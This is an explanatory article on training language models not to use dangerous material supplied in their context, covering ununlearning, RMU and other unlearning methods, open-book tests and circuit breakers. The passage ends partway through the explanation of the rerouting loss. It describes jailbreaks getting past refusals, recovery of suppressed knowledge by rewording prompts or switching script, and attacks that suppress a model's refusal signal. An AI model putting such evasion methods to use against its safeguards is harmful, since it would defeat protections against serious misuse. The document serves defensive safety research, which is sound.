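# Training language models not to use dangerous material supplied in their context

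## What danger remains after harmful knowledge is removed from a model?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns facts during training, when an optimization procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of text. Some of that text covers parts of virology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone do serious harm, so researchers have developed ways to keep this knowledge out of the weights or remove it afterwards.

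Even if harmful knowledge is completely removed from a model, a user, a search tool or a document store can put the missing material in its context, and the model can use it from there. Work on circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and related defenses addresses how much danger this leaves and whether further training can reduce it.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

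The context is the text a model reads when it answers: the prompt, attached files, retrieved documents and tool results. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between context and weights with a harmless example about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author from a set of fictitious biographies. If someone asks a model how his French-language books reflect his native Kuwait, and supplies nothing else, the model has to answer from its weights. If the prompt also includes a passage explaining that he draws on Middle Eastern culture and his childhood in Kuwait City, the model can take the answer from that passage.

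In-context learning is the ability to use facts or instructions found in the context without any change to the weights. The model converts the supplied text into internal activations, and uses the activations of earlier words to compute each new word of its answer. A definition on the first page of a document can therefore shape an answer about the tenth. Because the weights don't change, the model doesn't retain the material for the next user. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for picking up the format of a task from a few worked examples, and calls the absorption of new knowledge "context learning". The broader sense is the relevant one for dangerous material.

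Retrieval can add dangerous material to the context automatically. When a user asks a question, software turns it into a search of the web or a private document store and copies the best-matching passages into the context. The model then answers using both the question and the passages. The user does not have to find the passages or even see them. A model running as an agent, with permission to call tools, can start the searches itself.

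### Filtering, unlearning and refusal training

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models this way. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspect terms, and for part of the data a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents. In the main training phase, the keyword list alone removed 8.42% of all documents, many of them presumably harmless. The weakness of this approach is its low precision. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. They also report that leading developers increasingly filter anyway. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)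 defends the practice as the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a chosen subject. The forget set contains the examples whose effect a developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains those on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Exact unlearning guarantees a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the forget set. The simplest method is to retrain from scratch without that set. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this the field's "gold standard" but say it is often prohibitively expensive. Approximate unlearning costs less because it adjusts the existing weights, typically by lowering performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set. Bogen and colleagues object to the name because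 most such methods for generative models make certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) distinguishes unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of data, from safety training, which only teaches the model to refuse queries about it. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, can often expose the knowledge that safety training leaves in place.

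That weakness is a large part of the argument for removing harmful knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an unlearned model is inherently safer because it lacks the hazardous knowledge even if a jailbreak succeeds. This reasoning holds as long as nobody gives the model that knowledge again.

### The ununlearning argument

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), a short paper from Google DeepMind, challenges that condition. Its example is a hypothetical model with six elementary notions (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three concepts built from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped. A zebra is big and striped and gallops.

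Suppose a developer decides that a model must not reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has every component of "tiger", because those components are also part of "cat" and "zebra". A user can describe a big, striped kind of cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. If the developer also deletes "big" and "striped", the model can no longer reason about zebras. Real subjects share components in the same way. A model that can answer high-school chemistry questions has many of the components from which someone could assemble forbidden chemistry knowledge.

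The formal statement is brief. Let $M$ be the original model and $\hat{X}$ the material that the developer wants gone. An unlearning method $u$ takes both and returns a new model, $u(M, \hat{X}) = \hat{M}$. Shumailov and colleagues claim that an adversary can find a prompt for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}).$$

Given the right text in its context, an unlearned model behaves on the forbidden material much as the original model did without that text. This is called "ununlearning", and the term also covers knowledge that the model never learned.

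The argument applies to every unlearning method because it starts from the best result any of them could achieve, a model that never trained on tigers. If that model can learn about tigers from a prompt, better unlearning algorithms will not prevent it. The same argument applies to data filtering, since perfect filtering also produces a model that never saw the data. Bogen and colleagues make a parallel point about privacy. Even if a developer retrained a model without one person's records, the model could still infer something about that person's health by combining a few public details in a prompt with patterns it had learned from similar people.

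Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need content filtering, which they define as screening both the queries a model receives and the responses it gives. They say the filtering must be continuous, because any prompt could contain an attempt to reintroduce the knowledge. Their definition allows the filter to be outside the model or part of it, so a refusal trained into the weights would count.

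They are not optimistic about training a model not to use dangerous material supplied in its context. The developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and they doubt that the training would hold up against a determined adversary. Also, if a model refuses to help with one recipe among many, a malicious user learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

### How far the argument holds

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, and it does not define the $\approx$ sign or specify the length and content of the prompt. If the prompt contains the full answer, the claim is close to trivial, because the model only has to find the answer and repeat it. If the prompt contains only a definition and the model must work out the rest, it is a strong claim about reasoning that will be true for some models and subjects and false for others.

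Dou and colleagues tested something close to the strong version, using harmless material. Experts wrote 500 contexts full of knowledge absent from training data, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country or the documentation for an invented drone-delivery service, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the context, the solve rate was below 1%, so nearly all of the models' success came from the supplied text. Many failures came from ignoring what the context said. *UnUnlearning* assumes that the model is a capable reader, and at the start of 2026 that assumption was therefore shaky for long, intricate material. *CLBench-V* (2026) also cites earlier findings that models use evidence less well in longer inputs, and that their use of it depends on where it appears. However,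 newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and developers are working hard to raise these scores, so a defense that relies on models reading poorly gets weaker with every release.

The assumption already holds for simple lookup. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about filtered material when given a passage containing the answer.

The other assumption is that someone can supply the missing piece. O'Brien and colleagues point out in a footnote that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This objection is fair when the model only looks up text, but weaker when it explains a difficult paper to a novice, combines several documents or applies a general method to a particular problem, which are the things people want language models for. This suggests that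 the remaining danger is concentrated in material that is hard to use but can be obtained, since knowledge that nobody has written down cannot be pasted into a prompt.

In some cases an adversary may not need to supply much. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. In the tiger example, this would mean that the model supplies the definition as well as the reasoning. Like *UnUnlearning*, the paper argues about what could happen but does not measure how often it does.

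"In-context relearning" is easy to confuse with ununlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for cases where related text in the prompt revives knowledge that approximate unlearning had only suppressed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, saw this in a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. A little general context about the books brought back some of the model's familiarity with details that the context did not contain. This happens because the knowledge was not fully removed, so better unlearning could in principle fix it, but that would not prevent ununlearning.

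People who build removal methods largely accept that a model can still use dangerous material supplied in its context. Shilov and colleagues developed a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and then deletes those weights. They expect it to be as vulnerable to supplied text as data filtering is, and present it as one layer of defense among several.

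A model's ability to use supplied text is also useful. Peng and colleagues study material that a model should forget for legal reasons, such as book chapters and personal records, but a user who pastes in their own records is entitled to a good answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Any defense that stops a model from using supplied text will lose some of these benefits.

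### What a defense can do with supplied text

A user may paste in a passage on a subject that the developer removed from the model and ask a question about it. Software around the model can block the passage before the model reads it. Otherwise, the model can read the passage and then refuse to help, produce incoherent output, or give a fluent but wrong answer.

Peng and colleagues saw the last two happen by accident. They applied six unlearning methods in turn to a small model, then gave it the passage about Al-Kuwaiti along with the question. After one method, the model repeated a meaningless syllable. After another, it wrote a mostly grammatical sentence about the author's "Gulf-Fieber", a phrase with no basis in the passage. Only one of the six methods left it able to answer correctly.

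These outcomes affect users differently. A refusal is clear, and an honest user can go elsewhere, although it has the drawback Shumailov and colleagues identified. Incoherent output looks like a fault and comes with no explanation. A confident wrong answer is the worst of the three for a legitimate researcher, who may believe it. It may also waste an attacker's time, at least until the attacker checks it against the passage.

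The defenses discussed here train the model's weights so that it refuses, responds incoherently or makes errors. Input filters, which sit outside the weights, handle blocking.

### Open weights and access through a provider

A filter on the input is easier to build and update than a defense in the model's weights. The case for putting a defense in the weights anyway depends on who runs the model.

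In the closed-weight setting, a provider keeps the weights on its own computers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The provider can screen inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and decide which document stores the model may search. A defense in the weights then serves as a second layer of protection against whatever the filters miss. Attackers normally control only the text they send, though some providers also let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data).

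Anyone can download an open-weight model, choose whether to run it with filters, and attach any search tool or document store. Nobody can recall the copies. Any protection the developer sends with the model must therefore be in the weights, and users can tamper with it by changing the weights or activations directly, for example by fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) summarizes the position at the end of 2026: fine-tuning can rapidly undo unlearning applied after the main phase of training, filtering the training data holds up better, and actively suppressing the knowledge during that phase holds up better still. This comparison is based on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge to the weights, so it doesn't measure protection against a user who pastes the same material into the context, which requires no fine-tuning.

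So a defense against supplied text for an open-weight model has to work when the dangerous passage is in the context, and keep working after someone has altered the model.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

Experimenters cannot responsibly publish a test of real weapons knowledge, so they use a stand-in, usually the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Li and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, and the 1,273 on biology make up WMDP-Bio. The questions test knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still treats WMDP as the standard benchmark of its type.

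Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An early version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, though a high score does not prove that a model can combine what it knows into anything dangerous.

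A model can also answer some of the benchmark's questions correctly without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They made a stricter subset of 868 questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. For a second subset of 1,076 questions, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

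The scoring method also limits what the tests show about the defenses. Li and colleagues count the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. This gives the model no chance to refuse, and a score near 25% doesn't show whether it would have written nonsense or a plausible falsehood.

WMDP-Bio is ordinarily a closed-book test. The model is given only the question, so its score reflects the knowledge in its weights. An open-book test uses the same questions but adds a passage that contains the answer. O'Brien and colleagues built a matched pair of closed-book and open-book tests from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers in the forget set that accompanies WMDP-Bio. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question for each abstract. Each question was supposed to have one correct answer, which an expert would know without the abstract.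 A layperson was supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

The two scores are informative only together. A model that does badly closed-book and well open-book lacks the facts but can use them when they are supplied, which is the condition that Shumailov and colleagues warned about. If a model does badly on both, it fails to use the passage even though the passage contains the answer. The defense may have succeeded, or training may have damaged the model in general, and only a further test on unrelated subjects can show which. Because the abstract makes each question trivial, the open-book test measures lookup, not whether a model could reason from a definition in its context to the tiger.

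## Does unlearning stop a model from using text it is given?

Peng and colleagues found that approximate unlearning often damages, and sometimes destroys, a model's ability to use the removed information when its context contains it. They call this ability contextual utility. The people who designed the unlearning methods did not intend this effect.

### The two-term objective

Most approximate methods minimize the sum of a forget term and a retain term. Peng and colleagues write it as

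$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\lambda_f L_f(S_f, w) + \lambda_r L_r(S_r, w).$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's weights, $S_f$ for the forget set and $S_r$ for the retain set. The losses $L_f$ and $L_r$ are high when the model predicts a text badly, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each one counts. Training lowers the total. Because the forget loss is subtracted, this makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the retain term keeps its behavior steady elsewhere.

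The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent uses only this term, which raises the loss on the forget set for as long as training runs and tends to wreck the model. Gradient difference adds a retain term. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but pushes it down less hard as it falls below the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also supplies a reply to prefer, such as "I don't know".

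### RMU step by step

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alters a model's internal representations instead of its output. Li and colleagues introduced it with their benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used methods.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. RMU changes the representations of forget-set text so that later layers cannot extract useful information from them.

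The developer first picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random vector $u$ of length one, which stays the same throughout training. Let $h_w(t)$ be the representation of token $t$ at that layer in the model under training, and $h_0(t)$ the representation in a frozen copy of the original. For a forget-set text $x_f$ with $n_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|h_w(t) - c\,u\right\|^2\right].$$

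This is the average squared distance between each token's representation and the fixed point $c\,u$, where $c$ is a number that the developer chooses. It enters the total with a plus sign because training should make it small. Minimizing it moves the representation of every token in the forget set toward the same meaningless point. A large $c$ also makes the activations unusually large, and Li and colleagues found experimentally that later layers have trouble processing large activations.

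For a retain-set text $x_r$ with $n_r$ tokens, the retain loss is the distance from the original model's representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|h_w(t) - h_0(t)\right\|^2\right].$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term. Training computes this loss only at layer $\ell$ and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

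For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers. Li and colleagues also collected harmless biology texts to retain, but RMU worked better when the retain set covered unrelated subjects, because similar material tended to teach the model the forgotten subject again. They used Wikipedia articles instead. On Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, RMU cut the WMDP-Bio score from 75.3% to 30.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 72.6% to 70.6%. But scores on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget sets, dropped sharply, because nothing in the Wikipedia articles separated the hazardous material from harmless material in the same subjects.

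The forget loss applies to tokens that the model reads, and its formula is the same whether a passage comes from a training file or a user's prompt. If a user pastes in a forget-set text, RMU has already trained the model to turn it into noise.

### What happened to the supplied passages

Peng and colleagues measured the effect with TOFU, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, all written by GPT-4. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget some of them. No real document mentions these people, so the model knows about them only from fine-tuning. The benchmark also tests the model on the invented authors it should still remember, real authors and general facts, and combines these scores into a single measure of model utility.

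The main experiments used two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, and a 5% forget set of 200 questions about ten authors. Each model answered the questions closed-book, and then open-book with the reference answer in the prompt. (Peng and colleagues call these settings direct and contextual question answering.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked each answer right or wrong, and a human marker agreed with it on 97.5% of the 120 answers checked.

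In one question, the model must give the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. The fine-tuned Gemma model correctly answered Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After NPO it answered "George M. Al-Sabah", and after DPO it declined to answer, so both methods worked when the model had to answer from memory. Peng and colleagues gave an RMU-treated model the answer in three forms: a sentence stating the full name, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a longer passage giving the family name, first name and middle name separately for the model to combine. The model produced strings of unrelated word fragments all three times.

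Other methods failed in ways that were harder to notice. In one passage, an author named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After unlearning with NPO, the model wrote that she grew up in Tokyo and explained how Japan's geology had shaped her work.

All six methods lowered Gemma's open-book performance, by between 15.5% and 100% of its score before unlearning. The table gives the share of Gemma's answers marked correct for five of them, rounded to two places. It omits gradient ascent because that method ruined the model altogether. The table adds SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. Peng and colleagues ran both as extra baselines. UNDIAL, in the last row, relabels the forget set instead of penalizing it.

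| Method | Closed-book | Open-book | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Qwen3-8B did a little better. It scored 0.05 open-book after RMU, 0.84 after NPO and 0.97 after UNDIAL.

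The utility column helps show whether training broke the model in general. RMU scored zero on the open-book questions but has the highest utility in the table, so the model could still answer questions about other authors and the wider world. In these tests, it failed only on questions about the forgotten authors. But the open-book questions covered only those authors, and the utility questions came without a passage, so RMU may also have damaged the model's ability to read some unrelated passages.

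The suppression mostly survived messier contexts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote a long paragraph around the relevant fact, the RMU-treated Gemma model answered 1% of questions correctly. The suppression was weaker on PISTOL, a dataset of invented sales contracts in which the same companies appear repeatedly. After RMU, the open-book score was 0.25 on one set of forgotten contracts and zero on another. All scores on this dataset are multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 questions per set, so 0.25 may mean only five correct answers. Still, PISTOL's interconnected contracts are more like real subjects than TOFU's unconnected, invented authors are.

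### Why the penalty spreads

Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to what the forget term penalizes. Gradient difference raises the loss on forget-set answers, which changes the model's internal representations of the words in them. The model can then no longer use those words as evidence when they appear in a prompt. NPO lowers the probability of a particular answer to a particular question, so a model trained to avoid "Karachi" after a question about Hina Ameen still avoids it when the passage above the question contains that answer. RMU scrambles the model's internal representations of the text as the model processes it.

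Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found the same spread in a different experiment. They took MMLU questions unrelated to viruses and replaced one of the wrong answers with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the biology forget set. The accuracy of a model treated with RMU dropped by 19% relative to the original model, and six versions of the preference methods (DPO, NPO and SimNPO) lost 43% on average. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Forget-set words become the triggers, and the knowledge behind them is hidden rather than erased.

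RMU did the least damage of the original methods in that experiment but was among the worst in Peng and colleagues' experiment. The amount of forgotten text in the prompt probably explains much of the difference. A single forgotten term disturbs only one part of an otherwise normal prompt, while a passage about a forgotten author consists almost entirely of tokens that a model trained with RMU has learned to scramble.

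In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model relies on each word in a question by removing the word and recording how much less likely the model's answer became. On questions about news articles, unlearned models relied on largely the same words as before unlearning in 69.6% of cases where they still answered correctly, and in 35.4% of cases where they now answered incorrectly. On WMDP the gap was much smaller, 24.3% against 18.0%, so the change in which words the model relies on explains less about hazardous biology than about news. They also recovered a good part of the supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt.

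Li and colleagues, however, concluded that RMU does more than mask knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions directly from the activations of RMU-treated models, and the classifiers did barely better than chance. But the researchers also conceded that a method which edits only three layers may obscure knowledge more than it removes it. Given the later experiments as well, suppression seems the better description. The knowledge is harder to elicit in some ways than in others. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned TOFU authors in English passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script.

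### Relabeling instead of penalizing

Gradient ascent and NPO both maximize a loss, so training can continue long after the model has forgotten. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the model eventually collapses, and they designed UNDIAL to prevent this by training the model toward a fixed target.

Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "The author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". After "Basil", the original model gives its highest score to "Mahfouz". UNDIAL subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the score of that one token and leaves the others alone:

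$$z' = z - \gamma\, e_{x_t}.$$

Here $z$ contains the model's scores for every possible next token, and $e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a one in the position of the memorized token and zeros elsewhere. Converting $z'$ to probabilities gives a distribution in which another name is the most likely. The model then trains by ordinary loss minimization to reproduce that distribution, and the loss reaches its minimum when it does.

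Peng and colleagues credit this design for UNDIAL's good open-book scores, because it steers the model toward a different answer without penalizing the content itself. The explanation is reasonable, and the Qwen result fits it, but some of UNDIAL's advantage may come simply from forgetting less. On Gemma, it still answered 39% of closed-book questions correctly, more than a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. Across the methods in the table, higher closed-book scores nearly always go with higher open-book scores, and the three methods that reduced closed-book scores to zero did the same to open-book scores. The relabeling explanation also doesn't account for SimNPO, which uses a penalty but forgets about as much as UNDIAL and keeps more contextual utility.

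### Adding a context term

Forgetting a fact and losing the ability to read about it do not have to go together. Peng and colleagues added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(w) = -\lambda_f L_f(S_f, w) + \lambda_r L_r(S_r, w) + \lambda_c\, C(S_f^{\text{ctx}}, w).$$

The set $S_f^{\text{ctx}}$ contains the forget-set questions, each paired with the passage that answers it. For a question $q$ and passage $c$, let $P_w$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, and $P_0$ those that the original model assigns. The new term measures how far apart the two are, averaged over the set:

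$$C(S_f^{\text{ctx}}, w) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_w \parallel P_0\right)\right].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The target is whatever the original model would have written given the passage, so the formula does not include the reference answer. The forget term therefore trains the model not to recall the fact from its weights, while the context term trains it to keep using the fact when the prompt contains it. The original model never changes, so a developer can compute its predictions once and store them.

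Across RMU, NPO and UNDIAL, the average open-book score rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU's score rose most, from 0.00 to 0.99 on Gemma and from 0.05 to 0.97 on Qwen. The model that had produced word fragments now gave Al-Kuwaiti's name from all three passages. Average utility hardly changed.

Adding the context term made the models forget slightly less. With NPO, closed-book scores rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.20 on Qwen. Both increases equal the maximum of 0.06 that Peng and colleagues had decided in advance to accept when choosing $\lambda_c$. The context term also restored less of the models' ability to use the context when that context was difficult. RMU with the context term scored 0.61 when the fact was buried in a long paragraph, and 0.35 when the prompt contained the correct sentence and five that contradicted it.

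### Two claims that fit together

The ununlearning argument of Shumailov and colleagues, that supplying the forbidden material undoes the unlearning, concerns perfect removal. Peng and colleagues tested approximate methods that suppress knowledge, so their results only seem to contradict it. A model that had never encountered Al-Kuwaiti would treat a passage about him like a passage about any other unfamiliar person, and would have no trouble finding his name in it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained behaved this way with biology abstracts.

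Failure on a supplied passage is therefore a sign that the method fell short of the ideal, since it left the model bad at reading about the people it was supposed to forget. The context term removes most of this deficit. A model trained with it performs poorly closed-book and well open-book, much as a perfectly unlearned model would. For hazardous material, this means that the closer unlearning comes to behaving like perfect removal, the less it protects against supplied text.

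### A defect or a safeguard

Peng and colleagues treat the loss of contextual utility as a defect, and it clearly is one for users who paste in their own records. A fluent error like the one about Tokyo could do real harm if the document were a tax return.

The same failure might be desirable when the passage is hazardous. RMU was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, and its biology forget set consists of research papers, the sort of text a search tool would retrieve. If the effect carries over, an RMU-treated model could not explain such a paper to a novice, even with the full text in its context. This protection would remain in downloaded weights, unlike an outside filter.

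Ten invented authors are limited evidence for that conclusion. Peng and colleagues used two models that are small by current standards and studied only benign content. Their paraphrases and noisy paragraphs imitate ordinary use, not an attacker searching for a wording that the model could still read. Zhang and colleagues recovered unlearned information by changing prompts, and forgetting failed in Hindi script. Both results show that suppression depends on how a question is put. Neither experiment supplied a passage, so they give reason to doubt the safeguard but do not test it. Li and colleagues also exclude fine-tuning after release from the protection they claim for RMU.

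Whether unlearning stops a model from using supplied text also depends on the method. After unlearning with NPO or UNDIAL, models still answered more than 80% of open-book questions correctly. Only the methods that reduced the closed-book score to zero stopped models from using the text, and of these, RMU reduced general ability the least.

Even then, unlearning blocks too much. A virologist, a vaccine developer and a student with a textbook all supply text that resembles the forget set, and the drop in virology scores and the SARS-CoV-2 experiment suggest that they would get noticeably worse answers. Li and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. That can work when users reach the model through a provider's interface, but it doesn't help a student using downloaded weights, who gets nonsense with no explanation.

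On current evidence, the suppression is real and plausibly adds an obstacle to careless misuse of hazardous text, but it has not been tested enough to count as a defense against a determined attacker.

### The censorship objection

A method that stops a model from reading about pathogens would work just as well to stop it from reading about the history of a massacre. RMU takes a set of documents to forget, and its formula doesn't depend on their subject.

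Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, make the general version of this argument. They describe safety techniques as dual-use tools that governments and model providers can use for censorship and manipulation. Because some uses are contested, they call a use "misuse" only if it violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

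Ball and Hackemann discuss data filtering, preference training and runtime controls, but do not treat unlearning separately. Their reasoning extends easily to unlearning, and suppressing supplied text makes the problem of censorship worse. They observe that a model can still produce filtered information if later training or the context provides it. A reader in a censored country can therefore find a banned article elsewhere, paste it into the context and ask for a summary or translation. This workaround fails if the model garbles the article, and if the model responds with a fluent falsehood, the reader may not realize that anything is wrong.

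Ball and Hackemann raise objections to their own argument. Governments that want to censor have other means, including banning foreign models outright, and in liberal democracies the courts and legislation offer some protection. A provider that runs its own model can also block an article with a simple filter, so unlearning would add little to its powers. It would add more with downloaded models, because users can remove filters but cannot easily see what the weights suppress. The same property makes a defense in the weights attractive against biological misuse.

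They want alignment research to continue because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm. They ask for disclosure of how developers train their models, competition among providers, and standard tests of what information a model withholds. Paired closed-book and open-book questions could be one such test. A model that has never learned about an event should still be able to summarize an article about it. If it can't, but can summarize similar articles on other subjects, someone may have trained it to fail.

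## How do circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work?

Circuit breaking grew out of RMU, the unlearning method that pushes representations of forget-set text toward a random vector, and some of the same researchers worked on both. RMU is meant to remove a subject from a model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) also trained representations directly, but to interrupt the model when it processes or produces harmful content, even if it still knows the subject.

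Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can list all the prompts that might get a harmful answer, and a defense trained on known attacks often fails against new ones. The harmful answers are a narrower target because dangerous instructions are much the same whether the attacker obtained them with a role-play story or a string of odd characters. The internal states that produce them should therefore be similar too. A model also writes one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep it producing harmful text through many steps, and a defense can interrupt it at any of them.

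Later evidence gives some support to the idea that harmful content has its own representation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), by Abbas and Petrova, builds on the finding that a model's tendency to refuse depends mainly on a single direction in its activations. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared that direction with the one a classifier used to detect harmful answers. In six of seven models the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. The signal that a model is inclined to refuse therefore seems largely separate from the signal that it is producing something harmful, and an attack can suppress the first without hiding the second.

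### What the model trains on

Representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaking method, needs a forget set, which Zou and colleagues call the "circuit breaker set", and a retain set. For the forget set, they had a model without safety restrictions write short harmful requests in many categories and answers that complied. They dropped any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The retain set contained ordinary instructional conversations and harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

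When a model already refuses harmful requests, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct does, a harmful request puts it in a state that leads to a refusal. The developer wants to disrupt the state that follows when an attacker gets past the refusal, so Zou and colleagues added training examples that contained the harmful answer without the request. This lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also put refusals in the retain set to preserve the existing refusal behavior. Without those refusals, the ASR fell further, to 0.6%, but the model became worse at ordinary conversation.

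### Low-rank adapters

RR does not retrain all of the model's weights. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small additions to the weight matrices. If $W$ is one of the original matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ stays fixed and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and $A$ has 64 rows and 4,096 columns, so the two together contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. The small size limits how far training can move the model, and Zou and colleagues found that adapters made training more stable and preserved ordinary behavior better than changing the weights directly.

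"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" put adapters in every linear module in layers 0 through 20 and computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Training ran for 150 steps with 16 examples per step and took about 20 minutes on a single A100 GPU.

### The rerouting loss

For each forget-set text $x$, training compares two vectors from the same layer, $h_0(x)$ from a frozen copy of the original model and $h_w(x)$ from the model under training. The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity of the two, cut off at zero:

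$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_w(x)\cdot h_0(x)}{\|h_w(x)\|\,\|h_0(x)\|}\right).$$

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

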